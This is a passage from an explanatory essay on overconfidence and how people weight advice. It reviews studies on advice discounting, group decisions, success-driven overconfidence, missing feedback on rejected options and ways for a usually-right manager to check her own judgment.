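However, the overconfident participants were also less accurate. This is partly because overconfidence was calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so lower accuracy raises it. Participants with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate. The experiment therefore does not show that accurate people are especially likely to be overconfident. It is also weak evidence about someone who is right 90% of the time, since these participants got more than half of their first answers wrong.

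There was a clearer link between how well people weighted advice and how well they knew which of their answers were doubtful. People whose confidence was a better guide to their own mistakes weighted advice better, even when the researchers took accuracy into account. The third of participants who weighted advice best gained an average of 13 points from it, while the third who weighted it worst gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers. This gives the manager a reason to care whether the decisions she is 95% sure of turn out better than those she is 70% sure of, and not only how often she is right overall.

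Participants knew the advisers were artificial, and they learned the correct answer after every round. In an office, people also worry about status and motives, and they often wait years for results. The experiment isolates the difficulty of combining two judgments, which working in an office may increase or change.

### When the better judge gives way too easily

Other experiments find that the better judge can make the opposite mistake. In 2015, Mahmoodi and colleagues described an *equality bias* in pairs who make decisions together. According to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, which used the same kind of task, the better member of a pair gives too much weight to the worse member's opinion and the worse member gives too little to the better one's, so the pair benefits less from working together than it could.

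*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an earlier experiment of this kind by Bahrami and colleagues. Two people each looked briefly at a visual display, judged which part had more contrast and compared answers. If they disagreed, they discussed it and agreed on a joint answer. Pairs whose members were about equally good at the task were more accurate together than their better member was alone. If one person was much worse, the pair did no better than its better member.

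The proposed reason is that people tell each other only how sure they feel. Someone can feel sure because the evidence looked strong or because they underestimate how unreliable their own eyes are, and their partner can't tell which. An unreliable person who feels sure therefore gets more influence than they deserve.

*Making better decisions in groups* suggests social reasons as well. Members of small groups tend to treat each other as equally able and to match each other's expressed confidence, perhaps to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision. Giving a much weaker judge equal weight can reduce accuracy. If the manager's typical error is 1,000 units and a trainee's is 3,000, averaging their estimates raises her typical error to about 1,580.

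These findings are compatible with those on under-weighting. In a judge-adviser experiment, one person decides alone, usually in private, and gives advice about a third of the weight. In a pair that must agree, each person's opinion seems to get closer to half the weight by default. In both settings, people adjust too little for differences in ability. A manager with the final say is more like the person who decides alone, so she is more likely to give her colleague's opinion too little weight. But in a meeting where everyone has to agree, she might give too much weight to the opinion of a less able colleague.

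Simply making the better judge more assertive may not help. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* reports that testosterone made both the better and the worse members of pairs rely more on their own views, and the pairs did worse as a result.

### Two people who already agree

The manager may have settled on her answer with a deputy before the colleague objects. Minson and Mueller found in *The cost of collaboration* that pairs who made estimates together gave outside opinions much less weight than individuals did, because the pairs were more confident in their first answers. In *When two heads are worse than one*, Bownds (2012) quotes their conclusion that pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had used outside opinions as much as individuals did.

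Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013), in *Groups Weight Outside Information Less Than Individuals Do Because They Should*, replied that this was reasonable. If everyone is equally accurate, each opinion should count equally, so someone working alone should give an adviser a weight of one half, and a pair should give the same adviser one third. A pair's weight should therefore be two thirds of an individual's, and in Minson and Mueller's data it was about that. Pairs under-weighted advice, but no more than individuals did.

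In *Groups Weight Outside Information Less Than Individuals Do, Although They Shouldn't*, Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the two members of each pair had not judged independently. The pair had discussed each question straight away, so one person's first suggestion could pull the other towards it. This made their joint answer worth less than two separate opinions.

In *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019) report three experiments with 303 pairs and 194 individuals. In some pairs, both members wrote down their own answers before they talked. On the percentage questions from the original study, such as what percentage of households own pets, individuals were off by 16.2 points on average, pairs who started talking at once by 15.3, and pairs who wrote first by 14.2.

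Pairs who talked right away and pairs whose members first thought separately gave advice about the same weight, roughly two thirds of what individuals gave. The pairs seemed to assume that two people judge better than one and did not notice when the second person had added little. Schultze and colleagues conclude that pairs who talk right away should give advice somewhat less weight than individuals do, but more than pairs whose members first think separately.

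They also propose a formula for larger groups. If an individual gives an adviser a weight of w, a group of N people should be expected to give the adviser:

expected weight = [1 / (N + 1)] × [w / 0.5]

The first part is the fair share of one opinion among N + 1 equals, and the second is how far individuals fall short of it. If individuals give a weight of 0.30, a pair would give 0.20 and a committee of five would give 0.10. The formula describes what groups are likely to do, not what they should do. The researchers tested it only on pairs. It suggests that an objector who faces five people in agreement will have little influence, even if four of them took their view from the manager.

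### Doctors on hard cases

Doctors have more at stake than students estimating dates, including a professional reputation, and they must also decide when to ask for help. According to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013), Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder, and asked for a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each.

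The People's Pharmacy reports that about half of the physicians diagnosed the easier cases correctly, but only 6% did so for the most difficult ones. The physicians' average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. Physicians asked for more reference material on harder cases, but CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* reports that they mostly did not seek more tests or consultations.

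*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a later experiment with medical residents (doctors in specialist training), found a similar weakness. The residents wanted to consult extra resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy.

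These studies measure whether people look for help, not how much weight they give a colleague who disagrees. But they suggest the problem can start earlier, because a doctor who feels sure may never ask for the second opinion that would show the diagnosis to be doubtful. The written cases left out colleagues, patients and later symptoms, any of which might prompt a doctor in a hospital to think again.

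### Why people under-weight advice

Yaniv argues that people under-weight advice because they know the reasons for their own answers but usually not the reasons for someone else's, so their own answers seem better supported. This also explains why people who know more discount advice more, since they can think of more evidence for their first answer. On this account, under-weighting is an understandable mistake about evidence. Vanity is a less likely cause among students who answered in private.

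The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, point out that people also discount advice in unfamiliar situations, where they have hardly any reasons of their own. In a comment on *The cost of collaboration*, Minson wrote that Soll and Mannes had tested the explanation and found no support for it. She added that in her own unpublished work, asking people to consider a partner's reasons made them under-weight the partner's estimate even more, because they thought the reasons were poor. If this result holds up, hearing the colleague's reasons may not make the manager take him more seriously, and could give her something to argue with.

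Another explanation is that people start from their own first answer and don't move far enough from it. Wang and Du object that people discount advice even when they receive it before they see the question, when they have no first answer. They also note that people often don't move at all, which doesn't fit the idea that they start to move but stop too soon.

Wang and Du propose that people under-weight advice because they are confident in themselves and have limited trust in the adviser. They showed people photographs of coins in a glass, asked how many there were and then gave them advice. In their first study, people who were more confident in their own estimates gave the advice less weight, and people who trusted it more gave it more. Together the two ratings accounted for about half of the differences between people in how much weight they gave the advice. When Wang and Du blurred the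 photographs, confidence fell and the weight on advice rose from 0.36 to 0.45. People gave a weight of 0.51 to advice from a trained adviser and 0.20 to advice from an untrained one.

These results show that confidence and trust are associated with the weight people give advice, but not that the confidence was excessive. Participants' average confidence rating was 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6, only slightly above the middle, though Wang and Du call them very confident. The trained adviser was also more accurate, so people were right to trust that advice more.

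Low trust may be sensible, because outside the laboratory an adviser may be careless, know less than he claims or want a particular outcome. Wang and Du observe that experimenters usually tell participants only that the adviser took part in an earlier study, and nothing about the adviser's ability or honesty. People who have learned to be careful with strangers' advice may do the same in the laboratory, where it makes their judgments slightly less accurate. Wang and Du did not measure trust in the adviser's intentions, so their studies can't show how much this matters.

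The results of Zonca and colleagues suggest that caution does not fully explain under-weighting. Their advisers had no interests of their own, and in the second experiment participants knew each adviser's record, yet the weight stayed at 0.35. People may distrust machines for other reasons, so this does not rule caution out. The researchers favour the simpler explanation that people know how good the adviser is but have trouble adjusting each decision enough to reflect it.

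If the manager suspects her colleague's motives, she can deal with them separately from his accuracy. Suppose he runs a rival product line and his forecasts for hers have averaged 1,000 units too low. She can add 1,000 to his next forecast and then weight it according to the size of his remaining errors. If she ignores him because he is biased, she loses what he knows about the market.

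## Reading your own record: how success raises confidence too far

Wang and Du found that people who were more confident in their own estimates gave advice less weight, so it matters where that confidence comes from. Someone who is usually right gets much of it from her record of past decisions. A good record is evidence of skill and should make her more confident, but she goes wrong if it raises her confidence more than it should.

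### What a run of successes should do

Suppose a company hires 1,000 new managers. Half of them will be right 90% of the time and half 60% of the time, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is who. Before making any decisions, each manager should expect to be right 75% of the time. After five decisions, about 295 of the skilled managers and 39 of the less skilled ones will have been right every time. A manager with five successes in a row therefore has an 88% chance of being one of the skilled ones, and she should expect to be right on about 87% of her future decisions.

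So the streak should raise her confidence by about 12 points. The 334 managers with perfect records were right 100% of the time during the streak, but they will be right only 87% of the time on the next decision. Statisticians call this fall *regression to the mean*. Choosing people for their best results means choosing them partly for luck, and luck doesn't carry over. Since these managers' results fell without any of them becoming careless or overconfident, a drop after a winning streak doesn't prove that success changed how someone makes decisions.

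How much a streak of successes should raise a person's confidence depends on how much people differ in skill. If all 1,000 managers were right 75% of the time, about 237 of them would get their first five decisions right, and each should still be 75% confident in the next one.

### Taking too much credit

*Learning to Be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) presents a mathematical model of a trader who learns about their own ability but takes too much credit for successes. Psychologists call this tendency *self-serving attribution*, where people attribute their successes to skill and their failures to circumstances.

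The trader in the model has either high or low ability and doesn't know which. In each period they receive a private signal about what a share will pay out. With a probability equal to the trader's ability, the signal is right, and otherwise it is noise. When the share pays out, the trader sees whether the signal was right and revises their opinion of themselves. If a high-ability trader is right with probability H and a low-ability one with probability L, then after s successes and f failures:

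odds of having high ability = starting odds × (γH / L)^s × ((1 − H) / (1 − L))^f

Gamma (γ) stands for the size of the bias. A trader with a γ of 1 learns correctly. A trader with a γ above 1 gives every success too much weight but still weighs failures correctly.

For the new managers, H is 0.9 and L is 0.6, so a success should multiply a manager's odds of being skilled by 1.5, and a failure should divide them by 4. Suppose one manager doubles her odds after each success instead, which is a γ of about 1.33. While she keeps succeeding, the bias hardly matters. After five successes she expects to be right 89% of the time, when she should expect 87%. If she then makes a mistake, she should expect to be right 80% of the time, but she expects 87% because she gave herself too much credit for the earlier successes.

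The table follows a manager who is right 60% of the time and whose results match that rate at every stage. It shows the share of future decisions she expects to get right, starting from 75%.

| Decisions so far | Learns correctly | Doubles her odds after each success | Triples her odds after each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| 10 | 61% | 66% | 82% |
| 20 | 60% | 62% | 87% |
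| 30 | 60% | 60% | 89% |

The manager who doubles her odds after each success soon becomes about five points too confident, then slowly returns to an accurate view of herself. Gervais and Odean predict this pattern for the average trader, whose overconfidence grows early in a career and fades with experience. But the manager who triples her odds grows more confident the longer she works, because the six successes she overcounts in every ten decisions outweigh the four failures. In this example, that happens to anyone who multiplies her odds by more than about 2.5 after a success. Gervais and Odean likewise find that a low-ability trader with a strong enough bias ends up convinced of having high ability.

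Nobody in the example can be right more than 90% of the time, so the bias can't push anyone's confidence above that. But a real person who is right 90% of the time could come to believe that she is right 98% of the time.

### Forecasters after a good run

Company earnings are a convenient test, because forecasters publish a figure and the company soon reports the actual one. *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, by Hilary and Menzly (2006), looked at analysts who had predicted earnings more accurately than the median analyst over the previous four quarters. Their next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus, roughly the average of other analysts' predictions.

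Hilary and Hsu (2011), in *Endogenous overconfidence in managerial forecasts*, found the same pattern among managers who forecast their own firms' earnings. According to a university summary, HKUST (2012), the data covered 5,768 forecasts from 1994 to 2007. When a manager's run of accurate forecasts was one standard deviation longer, a typical difference between managers, the error in the next forecast was larger by 14% of the median error. The researchers blame self-serving attribution and argue that successful managers rely too much on private information and too little on share prices and analysts' forecasts, which amounts to giving other people's views too little weight.

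Forecasters should return to their usual accuracy after a good run because of regression to the mean, so a drop in accuracy is evidence of overconfidence only if they do worse than their skill would suggest. This is hard to establish. A researcher could compare each forecaster with their own long-run average, but that average includes the good run. Suppose someone is right on 14 of 20 decisions, including the first five. They are right on 9 of the other 15, or 60%, which looks like a slump next to their overall 70%, even if their skill and confidence never changed.

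After a good run, the managers also issued more precise forecasts, which is harder to put down to their luck running out. Greater precision would be reasonable if they had learned that they were good at forecasting, but then their forecasts should not have been getting worse. Greater precision together with larger errors looks like overprecision.

HKUST quotes Hilary and Hsu as saying that overconfident managers forecast worse than expected given their own skill and circumstances. They do not claim that managers with a good run forecast worse than other managers. They also think that overconfidence comes and goes, because a few poor forecasts bring a manager's opinion of her own skill back down.

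### Remembering the record as better than it was

The trader in Gervais and Odean's model remembers every result correctly, but real people do not. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied the managers of a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter the company ranked its managers, sent them the full ranking and paid them bonuses that depended on it. The median bonus was about 22% of quarterly base pay.

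The study took place in late 2015 with 239 managers. They predicted which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and the researchers paid about $22 for a correct answer. The managers also tried to recall their exact rank from the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. The researchers kept the answers secret from the company, so the managers had no reason to answer in a way that would impress their boss.

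47% of managers finished in a lower fifth than they had predicted, and 17% in a higher one. The rankings depended partly on luck, so this alone does not show overconfidence. Of the managers who finished in the top fifth in one quarter, only 43% finished there again in the next. On a scale from 1 for the bottom fifth to 5 for the top, the top group's average fell from 5 to 3.9, which is regression to the mean again. A manager who had just finished in the top fifth and expected to repeat it could have made a sensible guess and been unlucky.

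Huffman and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that used the previous eight quarters to predict which fifth each manager would most likely finish in. Only 77 managers had a long enough record for the comparison. Of these, 48% predicted a better result than the model did and 21% a worse one, so most of the errors were too optimistic even when the researchers allowed for what managers could have known.

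The managers also remembered finishing over 30 places higher, on average, than they had. About 56% recalled a rank more than ten places better than their real one, and 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. Managers with inflated memories were more likely to make predictions that were too high. Huffman and colleagues conclude that people want to think well of themselves and distort their memories to do so. The study can't show that the inflated memories caused the high predictions, since the wish to think well of oneself could have produced both.

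The best performers remembered their ranks accurately. They had little room to exaggerate and no reason to remember a lower rank. Someone who is usually right probably remembers her successes accurately too, and is more likely to misremember her middling results. For example, she might remember a product as a success even though it took three years to cover its costs and so failed the company's two-year test.

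Experience did little to correct the managers. Those with less than two years' experience predicted the right fifth 36% of the time, and those with more did so 35% of the time. The more experienced managers remembered their rank slightly better, with 78% misremembering it by more than ten places, against 83% of the less experienced. Gervais and Odean's model predicts that confidence will come down with enough feedback, unless the bias is strong. These managers received detailed feedback every three months and stayed overconfident. They also performed no worse than their colleagues, so perhaps nothing forced them to recognize the error.

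### Counting only the finished cases

People can also misjudge their skill even when they remember every result correctly, because they count only some of them. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2026) starts from investors' well-known tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. An investor who judges her skill by her completed sales will therefore see mostly gains and leave out the losses on shares she still holds.

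The researchers asked 1,479 clients of a Dutch financial institution how their 2019 returns compared with those of its other investors. On average, the clients placed themselves at the 56th percentile and were actually at the 55th. But investors who had sold more shares at a gain than at a loss placed themselves higher than investors with the same returns who had not. Their estimates were only about 0.4 of a percentile higher for each extra gain, and the gains may not have been the cause, since people who like to think well of themselves might also avoid selling at a loss.

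To test for a cause, Gödker and colleagues ran an experiment in which 301 people chose shares over two rounds while a computer decided which to sell. It sold shares that had risen for one group and shares that had fallen for the other. Everyone could see the results of their sold and unsold shares, and the researchers paid them for both.

| Average per person | Computer sold winners | Computer sold losers |
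|---|---|---|
| Sales at a gain, out of 8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Final value of holdings | $197.92 | $198.01 |
| Good shares chosen, out of 18 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Good shares they believed they had chosen | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Chance they gave themselves of finishing in the top half next time | 59% | 47% |

The two groups had chosen equally well and earned the same amount, but the people who had watched their winners being sold thought they were better at choosing. In a second experiment with 602 people, those whose winners the computer had sold went on to buy more risky shares, and more of these people bought too many. This can happen without self-flattery, because people who learn fairly from a lopsided set of results will still end up too confident.

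Something similar can happen with product launches. Suppose 12 of a manager's 20 launches covered their costs within two years. The company has dropped three of the other eight and still sells the remaining five, hoping they will recover. If she counts only the settled cases, she was right on 12 of 15, or 80%, but by the two-year test she was right on only 60%. Her count also leaves out the products she rejected, because the company may never learn how they would have sold.

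### When conditions change

A record can also be accurate and complete but out of date. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, studied 25 American airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before and after the government deregulated their industries, in 1978 and 1980. They measured how closely each company stuck to its strategy by how much figures such as marketing costs per mile or average journey length changed after deregulation.

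In both industries, companies that had been more profitable before deregulation changed less after it. The link was strong for airlines (a standardised coefficient of 0.83, where 0 means no link) and weaker for truckers (0.24). Companies that changed less also saw their profits fall further, though the result for truckers was only of borderline significance. Some of that fall was probably regression to the mean, because the companies that changed least had been the most profitable, and the researchers adjusted for size, market diversity and a new chief executive but not for earlier profits. Sticking to a winning strategy is also usually sensible, and becomes a mistake only when conditions change.

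Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, found a related pattern among chief executives who bought several companies. On average, the stock market reacted neutrally to an executive's first purchase and negatively to later ones. Executives were more likely to buy again if earlier purchases had gone well, but the market still reacted negatively to the later purchases. Regression to the mean would return the average reaction to about zero, the average for first purchases, but not below it. Billett and Qian put the result down to self-serving attribution, although the executives may have bought the most suitable companies first.

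Success also teaches people to do the work better. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations with a new technology. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than their successes. This fits self-serving attribution, since a surgeon can more easily blame circumstances for her own failure than for a colleague's. The surgeons' successes justified some extra confidence because they had improved.

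### Whether success makes people listen less

Few of these studies measure what successful people do when someone disagrees with them. Audia and colleagues came close with a laboratory experiment in which 168 students each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 simulated years. They gave some students, chosen at random, better tips at the start, so those students did well for reasons unrelated to their ability. After eight years the simulated government let companies compete across regions, and growth began to slow. Spending more and more on sales staff and advertising had worked until then, but it no longer did.

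The more successful students stuck to the old strategy for longer, and this hurt their results. Before each decision, students could pay $25,000 for the opinions of executives who had supported the company's founder, or the same amount for those of executives who had questioned his judgment. Audia and colleagues found that success led students to persist partly because it made them seek less information from the critics. The other reasons were greater satisfaction, higher goals, and more confidence in themselves and in the strategy. Chance decided who got the good tips, so better judgment to begin with can't explain why the successful students sought less information from the critics.

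Analysts' forecasts are a more direct measure, because an analyst who departs from the consensus is disagreeing with colleagues. *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) used more than 1.3 million forecasts from 1985 to 2001. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share and an analyst says $1.20. The analyst went too far from the consensus if the company earns $1.10, and didn't go far enough if it earns $1.30. An analyst who gives the consensus its optimal weight will make both errors equally often.

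Analysts moved too far from the consensus in about half of all forecasts (50.6%). But they did so in 67% of the forecasts that were more optimistic than the consensus and in only 41% of the more pessimistic ones. They seem to have given too much weight to whichever information was better news for the company.

Chen and Jiang then compared analysts of similar ability but different track records. Analysts at the 75th percentile of past results over-weighted their own information by 51% more than those at the 25th in optimistic forecasts, and by 30% more in pessimistic ones. This looks like the effect that Gervais and Odean predict, in which past success leads people to give others' views too little weight, but part of the gap may come from how Chen and Jiang measured ability. They used an analyst's whole career, including later forecasts, so of two analysts with the same ability score, the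 one with the better record so far must have done worse afterwards.

Chen and Jiang themselves doubt that overconfidence is the main reason analysts over-weight their own information. Among analysts with similar records, the more able ones did so less, which suggests to them that analysts have some idea how good they are. Analysts also over-weighted more on heavily traded shares, where a bold forecast can bring in more trading commission for their firm. In this explanation, a weak analyst with a lucky record knows that the consensus deserves more weight but departs from it to look skilled. If a manager dismisses an objection for the same reason, learning that she is less accurate than she seems won't change her behaviour, because she already knows it.

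## Finding the errors that ordinary feedback hides

The manager's 90% record includes the products she refused, but most companies never learn how refused products would have sold. A manager at an ordinary company can therefore remember every launch accurately and still miss most of her mistakes. She also has to decide how far to trust colleagues who disagree with her, and without results, people tend to rely on their own certainty. Both problems make it harder for her to notice when the colleagues she overruled were right.

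### Rejected options leave no results

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgments that research had shown to be poor. Part of their answer, which they repeat in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), is that people rarely see how the options they rejected would have turned out. An employer who turns down a job applicant doesn't find out how well that person would have done the job.

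Suppose a manager receives 100 proposals, approves 40 and sees 32 of them succeed. The success rate she sees is 80%, no matter how many of the other 60 would have succeeded.

| Rejected proposals that would have succeeded | 5 | 30 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate she can see | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Right decisions if she had approved everything | 37 | 62 | 80 |

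If 5 of the 60 rejected proposals would have succeeded, she is an excellent judge. If 30 would have, she was right no more often than if she had approved everything. If 48 would have, choosing 40 proposals at random would have given the same expected success rate of 80%.

Being stricter can improve a manager's visible record while making her decisions worse. Suppose the manager sorts another 100 proposals into 20 strong ones, of which 18 would succeed, 40 middling ones, of which 24 would succeed, and 40 weak ones, of which 20 would succeed. If she approves only the strong ones, 90% of her launches succeed, but she is right about only 54 of the 100 proposals. If she also approves the middling ones, her success rate drops to 70%, but she is right about 62. The stricter policy may still be better if the company can afford only 20 launches, because any proposal she missed could then have launched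 only in place of a strong one, which had a better chance of success.

Missing results also distort her view of the people she overrules. In the case where 30 rejected proposals would have succeeded, suppose her colleague disagreed with 30 of her decisions. He objected to 10 launches, 4 of which failed, and wanted to launch 20 products she rejected, 14 of which would have succeeded. He was right in 18 of the 30 disputes, or 60%. But she sees results only for the 10 launches, where he was right 4 times, so she wrongly concludes that she is usually right when they disagree.

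Einhorn and Hogarth modeled this kind of learning mathematically and found a wide range of conditions in which people could become overconfident in poor judgment and stay that way. Missing feedback doesn't always cause overconfidence. In the experiments in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, people who received no feedback underestimated how well they were doing. The manager, by contrast, gets plenty of feedback, and most of it is good.

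### When effort makes the choice succeed

People usually put more work into the options they choose, which also makes their judgment look better. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. If better service brings bigger tips, his predictions come true even if he can't tell the customers apart. He could test his judgment by giving some promising customers poor service and some unpromising customers good service, but he would lose money if his predictions had been right.

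Suppose every proposal the manager receives has a 50% chance of succeeding with ordinary support and an 80% chance with the company's best salespeople. If she assigns those salespeople to whatever she approves, about 32 of her 40 launches will succeed, even if she has no ability to pick products. Similarly, if her colleague predicts that a product will fail and she then works twice as hard on it, it may succeed, and his objection will look like a mistake even if he was right about the product's chances at the time.

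The problem also affects researchers who study how well experts choose. *Does peer review choose the best science?* examined 137,215 research grants from the US National Institutes of Health to see whether funded projects with better review scores went on to produce more. It compared funded projects only with each other, because money probably makes researchers more productive whether or not the reviewers chose well. The manager could similarly check whether the launches she felt surest about did better than the ones she doubted, provided they got similar support.

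### Judging dissenters by one's own certainty

Many disputes end without anyone learning who was right, but the manager still forms an opinion of how reliable her colleague is. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who don't learn the answer use their own confidence to judge an adviser. If the manager is 80% sure and her colleague disagrees, she gives him a 20% chance of being right and trusts him less. If she is 95% sure, she gives him a 5% chance and loses more trust in him. Her trust rises when he agrees, and it rises most when she was already sure.

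When a decision maker who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a stranger whose answers may be no better than a coin toss, it is reasonable to give the stranger a 20% chance of being right. That is too low for a colleague who is also right 80% of the time, since equally reliable people are each right in half of their disagreements.

Whether this rule identifies the better advisers depends on how closely the person's confidence matches her accuracy. Suppose the manager is 95% sure about every product in two groups. She is right about 95% of the familiar products but only half of the products for teenagers. The table shows how she would rate different colleagues if she averaged her estimates of how likely they were to be right.

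| Products | Colleague | Actually right | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Independent of her, good | 80% | 74% |
| Familiar | Independent of her, weaker | 60% | 58% |
| For teenagers | Independent of her, good | 80% | 50% |
| For teenagers | Makes exactly her mistakes | 50% | 95% |

On familiar products she rates both colleagues slightly too low but ranks them correctly. On products for teenagers, she rates the colleague who shares all her mistakes far above the one who could correct them. Like the friends in the bootstrapping argument, she is using her own answers to mark other people's. If she had known she was only 50% likely to be right about these products, the rule would have given both colleagues a rating of 50%. She would have learned nothing about either of them, but she would not have been misled.

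Pescetelli and Yeung tested their account in three experiments in which people judged which of two boxes held more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time, and virtual advisers gave advice in recorded voices. About half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual questions.

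In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' opinions did not depend on the participants' answers. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%, and some were more likely to be right when they sounded sure. Participants put more trust in the more accurate advisers and in those whose confidence was a sign of being right. The researchers found no reliable difference between participants who received feedback and those who didn't, but with only 23 people in each group, they could have missed a modest one.

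The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. The second adviser agreed with 83% of participants' wrong answers and 79% of their right ones, so this adviser's agreement should have made participants slightly less sure.

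Without feedback, people gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far people changed their answers, so they seem to have noticed something that they didn't express in their ratings. With feedback, people rated advisers mainly by accuracy but still gave extra trust to those who agreed with them more.

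The third experiment's analysis included 48 people, each with three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with them equally often. The advisers differed only in which correct answers they supported. One tended to agree when the participant was right and sure, and another when the participant was right but unsure. The second is more useful, since people are more likely to abandon a correct answer when they doubt it. With feedback, people trusted this adviser more than the one who backed their confident answers. Without feedback, they rated the adviser who backed their confident answers highest, though the gap between these two advisers could be due to chance.

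The advisers in these experiments gave no reasons, whereas a real colleague can sometimes win trust by explaining an objection. But the dots task also favours the rule, because people are usually surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones on such tasks. The rule would work less well for a manager who is wrong about some of the things she is surest of.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who judged each other in this way. Half started with a bias towards one answer and half towards the other. Without feedback, they came to trust mainly those who shared their bias. This preference shrank as they received feedback more often.

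A manager who trusts a colleague less will probably consult that colleague less, which makes a bad first impression harder to correct. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows mathematically that this produces biased opinions even if people average the results they see without error. Suppose a manager tries out many new colleagues, each of whom is right 80% of the time, and always learns the outcome. She asks a colleague for nine more opinions if the first proves right, but only one more if it proves wrong. Her ratings will average 74%, because she hears enough further opinions to correct a good first impression but too few to correct a bad one.

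### What declining advice does to confidence

People can also avoid disagreement by not asking for advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. For each event, participants could read advice that the language model GPT-4 had written beforehand. They rated their confidence in their own planning from 1 to 7 before and after planning each event, and nobody told them how good their plans were.

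People asked for the advice on 81% of the events, and the more confident they were in themselves, the less often they asked. Those who declined it became more confident in their own planning, while the confidence of those who asked stayed about the same. People who asked but made little use of the advice also became more confident in themselves. They are more like a manager who hears an objection and overrules it.

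This could have happened just because they had finished a task on their own. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 300 people and randomly chose who would see advice on the middle two events. Those who got no advice stayed about as confident as before, while those who got advice became more confident in themselves. So working alone does not seem to be enough to raise people's confidence, though choosing to work alone may be. The difference could also come from the kind of person who declines advice, since people chose for themselves whether to decline it.

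Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people who decline advice either take their finished plan as evidence that they can manage without help, or raise their opinion of themselves to justify declining. They lean towards the second explanation because, in the second experiment, the confidence people gained from seeing advice did not last until a later event. Nobody in that experiment could decline advice, so it is weak evidence on this point. The gain among those who declined was also small, leaving them about 0.2 standard deviations more confident than the other groups after the task.

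Declining the advice was not clearly a mistake. People who declined it covered only 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for those who took it. But the researchers had secretly removed one important step from the advice, and 30% of the plans made without the advice included that step, compared with 15% of those made with it. Without feedback, participants could not tell how much they had lost or gained by declining.

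### What to check

A manager can estimate how good her rejections are by trying a few of the proposals she rejected. If she picks 10 of 60 at random, at least three will succeed about 96% of the time if 30 of the 60 would succeed, but only about 3% of the time if 5 would. Ten trials are therefore enough to tell a good judge from a poor one in this example. The trials need the same support as her other launches, and the choice has to be random, because if she tries only the proposals she nearly approved, she will learn nothing about the ones she dismissed outright.

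She faces the same cost as the waiter. If she is a good judge, about nine of the ten trials will fail, so she may prefer cheap tests, such as selling a product in one town. She shouldn't run trials for decisions that are dangerous or impossible to reverse.

Following up overruled objections takes less effort, especially if she keeps a log of disagreements. She should compare the success rates of disputed and undisputed launches, not just count how often she was right. In the earlier example, 6 of the 10 launches her colleague objected to succeeded (60%), so she was right in most of those disputes. But 26 of the 30 undisputed launches succeeded (87%), so the products he objected to were riskier.

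If the disputed launches had done just as well, that would not prove his objections worthless. She probably overrules him only when everything else about a product looks strong, and those strengths can hide the weakness he noticed. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* shows this kind of distortion in simulated university admissions. In one simulation, an entrance test had no bearing on who completed a degree, and the university admitted the top 10% of applicants by their total score on the test and three other measures. Among admitted students, those with higher test scores were less likely to finish, because their test scores had let them in with weaker results on the other measures.

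She can also look at what happened when other people made the opposite choice. A competitor may have launched a product she rejected, or another branch may have hired an applicant she turned down. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* made this kind of comparison for research grants. In the life sciences, grant winners were on average more productive than the most eminent rejected applicants, but in the social sciences the rejected applicants were more productive.

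The life sciences result may partly reflect what the grant money paid for. That explanation fits the social sciences result less well, because the rejected applicants did better without the grants. But the social sciences comparison includes only the strongest rejected applicants, so it shows that the reviewers missed some good researchers, not that their choices were worse than chance. Similarly, a competitor's success with a product the manager rejected suggests that she missed a good product, not that she chooses badly overall. She should also look for rejected products that failed elsewhere, which she is less likely to hear about.

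## Keeping score: calibrating your certainty when you are usually right

The manager can work out how often she was right from a log of disagreements and their results. To find out whether she was as sure as she should have been, she also has to write down her confidence before she knows the result. If she waits until afterwards, she may misremember how sure she was, like the store managers who remembered their rankings as better than they were.

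### What to write down

The procedure has five steps:

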